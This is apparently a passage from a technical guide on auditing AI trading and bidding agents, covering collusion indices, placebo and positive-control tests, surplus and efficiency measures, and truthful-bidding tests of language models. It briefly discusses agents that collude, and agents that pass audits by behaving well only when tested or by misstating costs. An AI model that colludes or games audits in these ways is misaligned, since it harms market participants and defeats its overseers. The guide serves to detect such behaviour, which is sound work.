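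For the Kyle market, the natural measure is a trader's intensity b, its order per unit of the asset's value. Market depth s is the amount of noise trading relative to the variation in the asset's value. Suppose s = 1 and the market maker sets the price at λ times the total order. A trader with intensity b then expects to earn b(1 − λB), where B is the traders' combined intensity. With two traders, the best response to a rival's intensity b′ is (1 − λb′)/(2λ), so both choose 1/(3λ) in equilibrium. If the market maker also sets the price equal to the asset's expected value given the total order, λ is 0.471, and each trader has an intensity of 0.71 and an expected profit of 0.236.

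A cartel would choose the combined intensity that maximises B(1 − λB), which is 1/(2λ). Each trader would then have an intensity of 0.53 and earn 0.265, or 9/8 of the Nash profit. These figures hold λ at its Nash level, as Tran and Yu do for language models. If the market maker adjusts λ to the cartel's smaller orders, the cartel intensity is 0.50 per trader. Cartel and Nash profits are close, so profit is a weak signal of collusion here even before allowing for noise.

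### Placebos, positive controls and changes of scale

A placebo shows what score a measure gives when the property it tests for cannot be present. For collusion, the usual placebo is a myopic agent, which cares only about the current period and so has no reason to fear retaliation. Tran and Yu trained Q-learners in the Kyle market and scored them on an index where 0 is the Nash intensity and 1 is the cartel's. The forward-looking agents scored 0.86, but the myopic ones scored 1.24, so a high score is not evidence that the threat of retaliation deters the agents.

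The placebo should differ from the agent only in the feature under test. A lone Qwen3-8B trader raised its intensity by 0.30 when told in its prompt that others might know the asset's value, even though nobody else did. Adding an actual rival under the same wording had no clear effect (−0.07, give or take 0.15). Changing the wording and adding the rival at the same time would have made the wording's effect look like the rival's.

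Lopes de Moraes and De Losso use a cruder placebo to study whether prices recover after a disturbance. They fill the agents' tables with random numbers and rerun the test to see how often prices return to their old level without any learning. Another useful check is to run a deviation test with no deviation, because any response must then come from the test itself.

Positive controls check whether a test misses behaviour that is present. Tran and Yu told language-model traders to punish any rival that broke an agreement, then forced a rival to break it. When the traders could see each other's orders, their intensity rose by 0.34, which the test detected easily. When they could see only the total order flow, it rose by 0.06, too little to distinguish from zero. A negative result in a market that shows only total order flow is therefore weak evidence that an agent does not punish.

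When an agent does not show a property, the auditor may also want to check whether it was capable of showing it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote punishment rules by hand and stored them in the same kind of table their Q-learners use. The table could hold the rules exactly, so its size could not explain any lack of punishment in the trained agents.

Changes of scale test whether an agent responds to its market at all. If noise trading in the Kyle market doubles, every equilibrium order doubles too, whether the traders compete or collude, and the index stays the same. An agent that follows a fixed rule does not adjust. If two traders each order b times the asset's value, the index is

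4(1 − 1.414b/s)

This comes from placing their combined intensity, 2b, between the Nash total of 1.414s and the cartel total of 1.061s. With b = 0.6:

| Market depth s | Nash intensity per trader | Cartel intensity per trader | Index at b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.27 | −2.8 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.12 | 3.2 |

The same rule looks highly competitive in the first market, partly collusive in the second and more restrained than any cartel in the third. Real agents' scores also shift with market depth. Pairs of Qwen3-8B traders chose intensities of 0.80, 0.91 and 0.93 at depths of 0.5, 1 and 2, and their index rose from −5.1 to −1.2 to 1.4. At a depth of 1, two Mistral-7B traders scored 1.07, almost exactly a cartel's score, while losing money. Traders can score like a cartel and still lose money because the index measures how strongly orders rise with value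 on average, but not how erratic they are.

In the pricing game, the equivalent test multiplies every amount of money by ten. Tran and Yu's self-play model used a fixed markup of 50 cents, which looked competitive at first because the Nash markup was 47 cents. After the change, the Nash markup was $4.73, but the model still added 50 cents and earned about a tenth of the Nash profit.

Changing the currency scale can expose some fixed rules, but an index that stays the same does not show that an agent is behaving strategically. One of the models trained against a price-copying rival ignored price cuts and kept charging twice its cost, which gives the same index in any currency.

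### Number of runs and thresholds

The unit to count depends on the claim. If the audit concerns one finished agent, the independent unit is a session, meaning a fresh run of the market. If it concerns a training method, the unit is a training run with its own random seed, because a thousand sessions with one trained agent don't show what another training run would produce.

Tests within a session are not independent either. Tran and Yu forced 24 price cuts of 10% on GPT-5.2 agents, three in each of eight sessions. The rival matched them almost exactly, with an average response of 1.01 per unit of the cut and a margin of 0.11 if every cut counts separately. If each session counts as one observation, the lower limit falls to 0.77, still well above the 0.37 expected from a rival that simply maximises its current profit. A second test with larger cuts had a similar average response, 1.04, but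 its results varied more and could no longer rule out such a rival when counted by session.

With few seeds, an audit can only roughly estimate how often a training method produces bad agents. When four of nine training runs produced agents that enforced high prices, the 95% interval for the true share was 14% to 79%. Even after nine clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as 28%. If a method produces a bad agent 5% of the time, an auditor needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could run 1,024 pairs because tabular agents train quickly. Tran and Yu's small language models took three to four hours per run on a graphics processor, so 59 runs would take about 200 hours, and a frontier model would need far more compute.

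The auditor should fix the thresholds in advance, including the size of any forced deviation. In the nine-seed experiment, four seeds passed the enforcement test with a 10% price cut, but seven would have passed with a cut of about 16%. An auditor who chose the cut afterwards could report either figure. Running many tests creates a similar problem. Two of Tran and Yu's 140 tests on uninstructed traders found a significant response, when about three would be expected by chance.

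Controls can help set the threshold. Harrington recommends judging a test by its likelihood ratio, the probability that it flags a collusive algorithm divided by the probability that it flags a competitive one. Positive controls can be used to estimate the first probability, and placebos the second. If a test flags 90% of positive controls and 5% of placebos, the ratio is 18. If one agent in ten is collusive, a flagged agent then has a two-in-three chance of being collusive. A stricter threshold could raise the ratio but would miss more collusive agents, so Harrington does not suggest simply maximising it. These estimates assume that real colluders resemble the positive controls, but an agent told to punish is probably easier to catch than one that learned to punish.

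### The objection that tests miss what matters

Desai and Kroll raise two objections to dynamic testing, and Harrington responds to both. The first is that an algorithm has too many possible inputs to test. Harrington replies that the auditor is looking for a particular property. To learn how an agent responds to rivals, it may be enough to vary the rivals' prices across a representative sample of cost and demand conditions. The second objection is that a learning algorithm may have changed since the conduct that raised suspicion. Harrington replies that its response to rivals may be fairly stable even while it keeps adjusting other things.

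Hartline and colleagues are not persuaded, arguing that testers can cover only a tiny part of the possible inputs and that real inputs may differ from simulated ones. They also cite the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal bugs but never prove their absence. An agent might also behave well only when tested, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

A language model agent that sees 30 periods of two firms' prices, with 15 possible prices each, could face more than 10^70 different histories, too many to test them all. Inputs that seem irrelevant can also matter. Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to the prompts of 19 trained pricing policies, and 12 of them then charged exactly that price at least 90% of the time, though most had previously charged about twice their cost. Harrington's representative sample of costs and demand would not have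 included that line.

Hartline and colleagues propose auditing the data an algorithm logs while in use. This avoids the gap between test and deployment, so a firm cannot pass by behaving well only during tests. But the logs cannot show how an agent would respond to a price cut that never happened, and a seller can still pass by acting as though its costs were higher than they are.

The two methods miss different things, so an auditor with enough access should use both. Logs can supply realistic starting points for simulated tests, including the exact prompts and histories the agent saw. The auditor can then change a rival's price in each test. Tran and Yu also recommend testing situations that never arose in training. A violation found this way is good evidence about the tested agent in that situation. A clean result applies only to the situations tested and to effects at least as large as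 those the test detected in the positive controls.

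## Measuring efficiency

An auditor who assigned every value and cost can calculate allocative efficiency exactly, by dividing the realised surplus (the gains from trade) by the maximum surplus. Interpreting the score is harder, because a high one may be due to the market rule rather than the agents.

### Calculating the surplus

Suppose three buyers value a unit at $10, $8 and $6, and three sellers can each supply one at a cost of $3, $5 and $7. We can find the maximum surplus by matching the highest value with the lowest cost, then the next highest with the next lowest, until the next pair would lose money. The first pair gains $7, the second gains $3 and the third would lose $1, so the maximum surplus is $10, from two trades. The competitive price range is $6 to $7, with a midpoint of $6.50, because at any price between those limits exactly these two buyers and two sellers want to trade.

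*The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023) lists three causes of inefficiency: traders make unprofitable trades, they fail to agree on profitable ones, and traders who should have stayed out displace those who should have traded.

| Trades (buyer's value with seller's cost) | Surplus | Efficiency | Cause of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 with 3, 8 with 5 | 10 | 100% | none |
| 10 with 3 | 7 | 70% | a profitable trade did not happen |
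| 10 with 3, 6 with 5 | 8 | 80% | the $6 buyer displaced the $8 buyer |
| 10 with 3, 8 with 5, 6 with 7 | 9 | 90% | one trade lost money |
| 10 with 7, 8 with 5, 6 with 3 | 9 | 90% | the $6 buyer and the $7 seller should have stayed out |

All three trades in the last row are profitable, yet together they produce less surplus than the best two trades would, so counting trades can't replace adding up the surplus.

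If the two efficient trades take place at $7.90 instead of $6.50, efficiency is still 100%, but the sellers' surplus rises from $5 to $7.80 and the buyers' falls from $5 to $2.20. The $7 seller could earn up to 90 cents by joining in, so its absence needs explaining, and collusion is one possibility. Efficiency would fall only if the price went above $8 and the second buyer dropped out. In the auctions in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), any price between $80 and $100 is efficient, including the average of about $96 that language-model sellers obtained when pressed to make a profit. An efficient outcome doesn't show that bids were truthful either. Both models tested in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) allocated the item perfectly, though one bid its true value in every trial and the other in 3.3% of them.

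### What random traders achieve

The random traders mentioned earlier come from Gode and Sunder's *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993). Gode and Sunder ran a continuous double auction, in which a trade happens as soon as a bid meets an ask. Six buyers and six sellers picked prices at random between 1 and 200. In one version, the traders ignored their own values and costs. In the other, buyers never bid above their value and sellers never asked below their cost. According to a survey by Duffy, efficiency averaged 78.3% in the first version and 98.7% in the second, compared with 97.6% for human traders.

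A simple case shows why random bids do so well. A seller has one unit, with a cost of $0, and asks for a random price up to $10. One buyer values the unit at $10, and many others value it at $5. Each buyer bids a random amount up to their value. If the highest bid does not reach the ask, everyone tries again.

The crowd is so large that its best bid is always close to $5. Half the time the $10 buyer bids more than that, $7.50 on average, and these bids meet the ask 75% of the time. Otherwise the crowd's $5 is the best bid, and it meets the ask 50% of the time. The $10 buyer therefore makes 0.375 / (0.375 + 0.25) = 60% of the purchases, and efficiency is 60% × 1 + 40% × 0.5 = 80%. This is about the worst result in Sunder's version of the model. Random bidders with high values win more often because their bids range higher, and little efficiency is lost when a rival with a similar value buys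 instead.

Gode and Sunder attributed most of the efficiency to the market rule. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that the ban on loss-making offers cannot be part of that rule, because an exchange could not enforce it without knowing what a unit is worth to each trader. The ban is a trait of the trader, so the rise in efficiency from 78.3% to 98.7% is due to the traders. The distinction matters for learned agents because they may well make loss-making offers. An auditor can run random traders with and without the ban to separate the benefit of avoiding losses from the benefit of more sophisticated behaviour.

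The result also depends on the market deleting all outstanding bids and asks after every trade, which Gode and Sunder described as a simplification. Deletion gave the random traders new chances to draw a good price. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011), in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, compared markets of 200 random traders with and without this step. When each trader had only one chance to make an offer, mean efficiency was 91% with deletion and 50% without it. The worst of 500 runs with deletion was more efficient than the best run without it. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* adds that learning raises efficiency sharply when the market keeps old offers and slightly lowers it when the market deletes them.

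Some markets are also harder for random traders than for people. Duffy describes an experiment by Van Boening and Wilcox in which sellers paid a large cost only if they decided to trade. Efficiency fell well below its usual level with human traders and was much lower still with random traders.

Random traders are therefore the natural placebo for efficiency, provided they trade under exactly the same rule, with the same values and the same number of turns. One way to use them is to ask how much of the remaining surplus the agents captured:

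(agents' efficiency − random traders' efficiency) / (1 − random traders' efficiency)

An efficiency score of 95% means that the agents closed 44% of the gap between random traders' score and 100% if random traders score 91%, but 90% of that gap if random traders score only 50%.

These scores describe the whole market. To assess one agent, the auditor can hold the other traders fixed, replace the agent with a random trader and compare the scores from the two runs.

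### Distance from the competitive price

The usual measure of price quality, α, is the root-mean-square difference between trade prices and the competitive price, as a percentage of the competitive price. In the example, two trades at $7.90 give α = 1.40 / 6.50 = 22%, although efficiency is 100%. One trade at $5.10 and one at $7.90 also give 22%, so the auditor should report the average price as well. Profit dispersion (Ladley, 2012, *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*) is the root-mean-square difference between each trader's profit and its profit at the competitive price. With both trades at $7.90, four of the six traders' profits differ from their competitive levels by $1.40, which gives a dispersion of $1.14.

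Random traders do much worse on price than on efficiency. In Gjerstad and Shachat's comparison, the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for random traders, 1.70 for humans, and 1.74 for a simple rule that used past trades to estimate which offers others would accept. Duffy reports Cliff and Bruten's finding that random traders' prices centre on the competitive price only when supply and demand are roughly mirror images.

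Prices among traders without memory become less scattered within a period, because the traders with the most to gain tend to trade first and leave a narrower range of possible prices. These traders cannot improve from one period to the next, so improvement across periods is better evidence of learning than improvement within one.

Prices can stabilise at the wrong level. In *Adaptive Agents in Spatial Double-Auction Markets* (2025), sellers trained by reinforcement learning traded industrial by-products. Their prices stabilised near the outside market price when the material was scarce and near the cost of disposing of it when it was plentiful. According to the paper, prices were expected to stabilise anyway because the sellers experimented less and less over time.

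Distance from the competitive price matters most when the audit is about who gets the surplus, or when people outside the market use the price to plan. Speed of convergence matters when values change often or traders meet only a few times, because a market that needs twenty rounds to converge may never do so.

### Language models in double auctions

In the language-model markets described earlier, Struski and colleagues copied a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith in which the competitive price was $2.00. In Smith's session with human traders, α fell from 11.8% in the first round to 3.5% in the fifth. For GPT-5.4 mini, it fell from 27.6% to 11.7%, while efficiency rose from 79% to 91%. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, α did not fall steadily.

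The two kinds of measure can give opposite results. In the first round, GPT-5.4 agents traded at an average price of exactly $2.00, but they averaged only 2.6 trades and efficiency was 47%. They mostly waited to accept until the bid and ask were almost equal, whereas Gemini agents accepted when the two were still about 50 cents apart. GPT-5.4 mini agents, by contrast, averaged 6.2 trades in the last round. Five well-matched trades would have captured the whole surplus, so much of the loss probably came from the wrong traders taking part.

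Struski and colleagues compare their agents with humans and with the theoretical maximum, but not with random traders. Each round allowed 300 turns, or about 13 per trader, so random traders who avoided losses would have had many chances to close a deal. GPT-5.4 may well have done worse than such traders. The researchers acknowledge that a longer round might have helped it.

*Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) kept the values, costs and instructions fixed and changed only the market rule. Four buyers and four sellers could together gain at most 120 per period, from three trades. In the call market, everyone submitted a sealed offer and the rule matched high bids with low asks. In the posted markets, one side named prices and the other side accepted or passed. In bargaining, random pairs each made one proposal. The table gives efficiency in per cent.

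| Market rule | Average | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 88.6 | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 |
| Continuous double auction | 71.5 | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 |
| Sellers post prices | 66.5 | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 |
| Buyers post prices | 66.2 | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 |
| Bargaining in pairs | 56.4 | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 |

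Gemini appears perfectly efficient in the call market but is the least efficient of the four agents in the double auction, so an efficiency score describes an agent only under a particular market rule. Bargaining produced the prices closest to the competitive range but the lowest average efficiency, because many pairs never traded. When sellers posted the prices, buyers received 83.7% of the surplus. These prices were low because the sellers made generous offers, but an auditor who looked only at the prices might suspect the buyers of colluding.

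Chupilkin's double auction gave each agent only one turn per period. Under the same condition, LiCalzi and colleagues' random traders realised about half the surplus, so the agents' average of 71.5% may be a respectable result. The two markets differ too much to be sure without running random traders in Chupilkin's auction as a placebo.

*Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) did include random bidders. In the first episodes, its language-model agents traded more energy than the random bidders or a simple learning algorithm, which first had to try out different prices. But higher trading volume does not necessarily mean higher surplus, as the three-trade example shows.

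Training an agent to bargain harder can reduce efficiency. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) tested sellers built on the model Qwen3-14B against GPT-4.1, in negotiations where a profitable deal was possible. The original model closed 97% of deals and kept 39% of the surplus in those deals. After supervised fine-tuning, it kept 58% but closed only 49%. Multiplying the two figures suggests that its share of all available surplus fell from about 38% to 29%, so the fine-tuning hurt the seller as well as the market. After reinforcement learning, the seller's results were close to the original model's, with 99% of deals closed and a 40% share. Fine-tuning a smaller model as a buyer raised both its deal rate and its share, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

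Newer models have since replaced those in these experiments. An auditor should reuse the set-ups and not assume that the scores carry over.

### How much the price reveals

Allocative efficiency is of little use as a measure when an asset is worth the same to everyone, as is roughly true of a share or a bet on an election, because changing the asset's owner then creates no surplus. A market for such an asset is useful mainly because its price combines what different traders know, so the auditor should measure how much of their private information the price reveals.

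In the Kyle market, the price accounts for exactly B² / (B² + s²) of the variance in the asset's value, where B is the informed traders' combined trading intensity and s is the standard deviation of the noise traders' orders divided by that of the asset's value. With two competing informed traders and s = 1, B is 1.414, so the reference value is about 67% rather than 100%. This share falls if the traders collude by trading less.

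*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested language models in a prediction market with three traders. Together, the traders always had enough information to answer a yes-or-no question. A contract on the correct answer pays 1, so its price should approach 1. Across 1,772 markets, the median price was almost 1 in the two easier set-ups and 0.73 in a harder one. In the hardest, it was 0.50, which gave no indication of the answer. That set-up required traders to reason about what others had inferred from what others knew. People also tend to fail at this kind of reasoning beyond about two steps. Longer trading, public messages and instructions to think strategically made no significant difference.

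A minority of markets were confidently wrong, which the median does not show. A logarithmic error does, because a price of 0.50 on the correct answer scores 0.69 and a price of 0.01 scores 4.61. In a follow-up with stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), prices were right more often in the three easier set-ups. In the hardest, prices were near 0.50 instead of confidently wrong. The markets still failed to combine the information, but a price near 0.50 does less harm to anyone who relies on it.

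### When the values are unknown

In a real market the auditor sees bids and asks but not values and costs. Treating bids and asks as the true values and costs makes almost any order book look efficient. If the buyer with a value of $8 bids only $5.50 and the seller with a cost of $5 asks $6.50, they don't trade and no trade appears worthwhile, although $3 of surplus was lost.

Asikis and Nax (2026) offer a partial solution in *An 'Inverse' Experimental Framework to Estimate Market Efficiency*. Using 104 experimental markets in which researchers had assigned the values, they trained statistical models to predict efficiency from the bids, asks and prices alone. The predictions were reasonably accurate from the earliest offers and improved as trades came in.

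But the traders in those markets were human, and learned agents may set their offers differently relative to their values. In Struski and colleagues' experiment, once one side had made an opening offer, GPT-5.4 agents on the other side almost always opened at exactly their own value or cost. Before estimating efficiency from learned agents' records, an auditor should retrain the prediction model on test markets that contain copies of those agents.

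## Testing whether agents bid truthfully

In a test market, the auditor sets the agent's values and can compare each bid with the corresponding value. The auditor needs to check separately whether the agent reports its true value where that is optimal and how much profit it loses when it doesn't, because an agent can misreport in almost every auction and lose almost nothing. The test compares bids with the value the agent was given, which differs from the user's true value if the user lied to the agent.

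### Why truth is optimal in a second-price auction

In a second-price auction, an agent's bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays, so bidding its true value is always optimal. Suppose an agent values an item at $40. Bidding $35 instead changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between $35 and $40, and the agent then misses a profitable trade. Bidding $45 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between $40 and $45, and the agent then pays more than the item is worth to it.

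This argument assumes that the price is set by a genuine rival's bid. *Open vs. Sealed* (2026) points out that the seller, or someone working with the seller, can submit a fake bid to raise the price. A seller who sees the bids first could charge the winner almost its full bid. Bidding below value would then make sense, as it does in a first-price auction, so the auditor has to check how the auction actually runs before counting a low bid as an error.

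### How much a misreport costs

Suppose the agent faces two truthful rivals whose values are equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $50. The chance that both bid below b is (b/50)². An agent with value v that bids b, up to $50, then has an expected profit of

(v b² − ⅔ b³) / 2,500

For a value of $40, this gives:

| Bid | Chance that the misreport changes the result | Expected profit | Expected loss |
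|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | – | $8.53 | – |
| $39 | 3% | $8.52 | $0.02 |
| $35 | 15% | $8.17 | $0.37 |
| $30 | 28% | $7.20 | $1.33 |
| $20 | 48% | $4.27 | $4.27 |
| $45 | 17% | $8.10 | $0.43 |

An agent that bids $35, 12.5% below its value, gives up only about 4% of its expected profit. Doubling the deviation to $10 nearly quadruples the loss, because the misreport changes the result more often and costs more when it does.

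Small deviations from truthful bidding are also hard to unlearn. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) shows that raising a bid by one step changes the payoff only when the rival price that decides the auction equals the old bid. In the paper's example, raising a bid from $39 to $40 changes the payoff in 3% of auctions and never gains more than $1. An agent that learns by trial and error may therefore settle on a bid slightly different from its value, and an auditor shouldn't treat that difference as evidence of a strategy.

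### Running the test

The auditor draws a value for the agent and bids for its rivals, gives the agent the rule and its value, and records its bid. The auditor then repeats this with fresh draws. Here are four draws for an invented agent:

| Value | Bid | Highest rival bid | Profit | Profit from a truthful bid | Lost profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35 | 22 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| 40 | 35 | 38 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
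| 12 | 14 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 28 | 27 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

Signed deviation, the average of bid minus value, is −1.25, so the agent tends to bid too low. Overbids and underbids partly cancel in that figure, so the average absolute deviation is larger, at 3.75. Shah and colleagues divide this by the average optimal bid, here 29.25, to compare auctions with different values. The resulting scaled absolute deviation is 12.8%. Lost profit is 4 out of a possible 20, or 20%.

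Scoring both bids against the same rival bids, as the table does, takes far fewer draws than comparing average profits from two separate sets of auctions. For the $35 bid in the earlier example, estimating the loss to within 10 cents would take about 400 draws with the same rival bids, but more than 75,000 draws in each set with separate auctions, because profits vary much more than losses.

Testing an agent on new values is more useful than repeating old ones. In *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026), which tested language models in second-price auctions, about 40% of the models' written plans were exact duplicates, because a model usually responded to the same value in the same way. It also helps to run a scripted bidder that always bids its value, because if it scores anything other than zero on any measure, the test has an error.

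Lost profit is also a useful measure under rules where truthful bidding is not optimal, as long as the auditor can calculate the best bid. Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026), in *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, gave six small reasoning models a value and a menu of bids, each with an estimated chance of winning, in auctions where the winner pays its own bid. The best bid maximises the chance of winning multiplied by the profit from winning (value minus bid). When win chances were built from eBay prices and reasoning was cut off at 768 tokens (short pieces of text), wrong answers cost 7–17% of the surplus that a calculator's bids would have earned. Wrong answers leaned towards the highest bid on the menu. With up to 4,096 tokens, five of the models closed 91–100% of the gap between bidding without reasoning and bidding with the calculator. An agent should therefore have the same reasoning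 limit in the test as in use.

For a new rule with no known best bid, the auditor has to search for profitable misreports, which a later section covers.

### Sealed bids and ascending clocks

The same auction rule can be easy or hard to play well, depending on how the auction collects bids. In an ascending clock auction, the price rises in small steps, and at each step every remaining bidder decides whether to stay or drop out. The last bidder remaining wins and pays the price at which the last rival dropped out. If everyone stays until the price reaches their value, the winner and price are the same as in a truthful second-price auction, to within one price step.

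Economists explain the difference with obvious strategy-proofness, a concept Shengwu Li introduced in 2017. A rule has this property if, wherever an agent could first depart from truthful play, the worst result of continuing truthfully is at least as good as the best result of departing. Suppose the clock is at $30 and the agent's value is $40. If the agent leaves, it earns nothing. If it stays and plans to leave at $40, the worst it can do is also earn nothing, so staying can't leave it worse off than leaving.

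The sealed-bid version fails this test. Bidding $40 earns a profit of zero at worst, while bidding $35 earns a profit of $40 at best, if both rivals bid zero. To see that $40 is the better bid, the agent has to compare the two bids for each possible highest rival bid.

Zhu and colleagues ran both versions with three bidders and values from $0 to $49. They did not tell agents when rivals dropped out of the clock auction, so the clock gave agents no extra information about competitors. The table shows the average signed deviation in dollars.

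| Model | Sealed bid | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

All four models bid too low in the sealed-bid auction and came closer to their values in the clock auction. Some sealed bids were $10 to $20 away from the agent's value, but errors this large mostly disappeared in the clock auction.

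Clock auctions are harder to score. The winner never leaves, so an auditor learns only that it was willing to pay at least the final price. The logs also listed bidders in the order they left, so an earlier analysis that assumed a fixed order matched bidders to the wrong values and made the errors of newer models look about ten times larger. In Shah and colleagues' study, GPT-5-mini stated the optimal strategy outright but never completed the step-by-step procedure, so it has no clock score. An auditor who looks only at usable bids could miss an agent that understands the auction but can't operate its interface.

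### Explanations that change bids

Developers can edit an agent's prompt even when the auction rules are fixed. Zhu and colleagues kept the sealed-bid auction and added different pieces of text to the prompt. They also asked for a short plan before each bid and counted how often the plans used the kind of reasoning that the text was meant to encourage.

| Added text | Plans with the targeted language | Average absolute deviation |
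|---|---|---|
| "Your bid determines IF you win, not WHAT you pay" | 0% → 0% | $3.20 → $1.95 |
| The possible outcomes, laid out as two paths | 33% → 33% | $3.20 → $1.29 |
| Consider the worst case for each bid | 2% → 43% | $3.24 → $3.07 |
| Consider what the other bidders will do | 28% → 43% | $3.16 → $3.93 |
| Adopt a risk-averse personality | 29% → 99% | $3.20 → $4.71 |

The two explanations that improved the bids barely changed the language measured in the plans. In 600 plans, the agents never repeated the point that a bid determines whether they win, not what they pay, even though they had just read it. The worst-case prompt changed the plans but did not clearly improve the bids. Asking agents to think about their rivals made the bids worse, although the best bid here does not depend on what rivals do.

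The evidence for the two improvements is moderate. Each is statistically significant as one of four planned comparisons, but narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold after correction for all 20 interventions. Absolute deviation fell for all four models under both interventions. When the prompt laid out the outcomes, Claude's absolute deviation fell from $2.02 to $1.11, but its signed deviation did not improve because its overbids and underbids had already been cancelling out.

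An agent's plan does reveal what it is about to do, since the bid nearly always matched any amount the plan named. The agents usually planned to bid a little below value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense when winners pay their own bids but was wrong for the auction they were in. GPT-4o bid between 82% and 88% of its value on average whether the winner paid the first-, second- or third-highest bid. With three bidders, the equilibrium bids would be two thirds of the value, the full value and twice the value, respectively.

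This suggests a simple extra test, in which the auditor changes only the payment rule and checks whether the bids move in the right direction. An agent that bids the same under every rule isn't responding to the rule, so a good score under one of them may be luck.

Vague information about a bidder's own value can also distort its bids. In *InfoBid*, Yin (2025) told some GPT-4o bidders in a second-price auction only roughly where their value ranked, for example among the highest, and not the exact figure. Their bids became less truthful, but telling them their group's average value as well reduced the effect. Bidders who don't know their exact value have to estimate it first, so a test meant to measure only truthfulness should state the value exactly.

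### Seven auctions, five models and people

Shah and colleagues used scaled absolute deviation to compare five models with human bidders in seven kinds of auction. The human figures are approximate because they were reconstructed from the summary statistics of published experiments. The table gives the deviations as percentages. A dash means there were fewer than ten usable bids.

| Auction | Humans | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-5-mini | Llama-3-8B |
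|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, independent values | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 54.9 |
| Second-price, related values | 9.3 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 53.1 |
| Open clock, related values | 3.5 | 0.8 | 5.7 | – | – | – |
| Closed clock, related values | 5.8 | 0.5 | – | 1.3 | – | – |
| First-price, independent values | 24.8 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 0.1 | 38.2 |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2 | 40.6 | 27.2 | 30.9 | 14.8 | 32.3 |
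| First-price, common value | 47.6 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 59.5 | 30.2 | 53.7 |

Only the first four rows measure truthfulness. The others measure distance from a theoretical benchmark that differs from the bidder's own estimate of the item's worth. In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to everyone, but each bidder sees only a noisy estimate. The bidder with the most optimistic estimate tends to win, so anyone who ignores this pays too much. An agent that passes a truthfulness test can therefore still bid badly when it has to work out what an item is worth. GPT-5-mini bid almost perfectly when bidders knew their own values but made substantial errors in common-value auctions.

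Bidders with similar scores can make opposite mistakes. In the second row, GPT-4o scores about the same as people, but 92% of its errors were underbids, while 80% of people's errors were overbids. Underbidding only makes an agent miss profitable trades, whereas overbidding can make it lose money, so a firm setting loss limits needs to know which way its agent errs.

Scores also vary between studies of the same model. Zhu and colleagues used nearly the same second-price auction with independent values. Their GPT-4o agents underbid by $3.30 on average, which implies a scaled deviation of at least 13%, compared with 8.7% here. For Gemini, the deviation was at least 6.7% in their study and 3.0% here. Differences in the prompts are one possible reason.

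Shah and colleagues also described the sealed-bid auction to the models as if it were a clock auction, without changing the rule. The scaled deviation fell from 11.8% to 6.2% for GPT-4o but rose from 5.0% to 9.3% for Gemini. For Claude it fell slightly, from 8.1% to 7.1%, yet the share of its bids within 2% of its value dropped from 28% to 7%. Claude had mixed truthful bids with large errors, but under the new description it underbid by a small amount almost everywhere. Whether this is an improvement depends on the measure. Claude would probably do better under the new description if measured by lost profit, which gives more weight to large errors.

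### Efficient but untruthful

Albayaydh and Zhao tested two models. Both were fully efficient, but only one was reliably truthful. Three bidders competed under a second-price rule, with values such as 90, 65 and 40. When given the highest value, 90, Llama 4 Scout bid exactly that amount in all 30 trials. Llama 3.1 8B did so in only one trial, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that strategy-proofness worked for only one model.

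The difference in behaviour is real, but it probably cost the second model nothing. If the bidder with a value of 65 bid about that much, any bid between 75 and 100 would have won the item at the same price. The average bid was less than 1 below the true value, although counting only exact matches makes the result look like an almost total failure. Because the bidders' values were so far apart, the test could not show whether the habit would lose money in other auctions. Against a rival bidding 80, for example, a bid of 75 would give up a profit of 10. Drawing new values for every auction would settle the question.

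Efficiency can also stay at 100% when the misreports are large. If every bidder bids a third below its value, the item still goes to the bidder with the highest value, but the seller receives a third less.

The first run of this experiment made Llama 4 Scout look less truthful than it was. The program that extracted bids took the first number in each response, which could be the number of a reasoning step, instead of the last, which was the bid. Khaleti and colleagues found a subtler version of this problem. When they asked Phi-4-mini-reasoning for its answer without first closing its reasoning section, the model covered 42% of the gap between no reasoning and the calculator. When they closed the section first, the same reasoning covered 84% of the gap. Testing with a scripted bidder won't expose such errors unless its replies look like the model's, so the auditor should also compare a sample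 of raw responses with the recorded bids.

### What these results say about newer models

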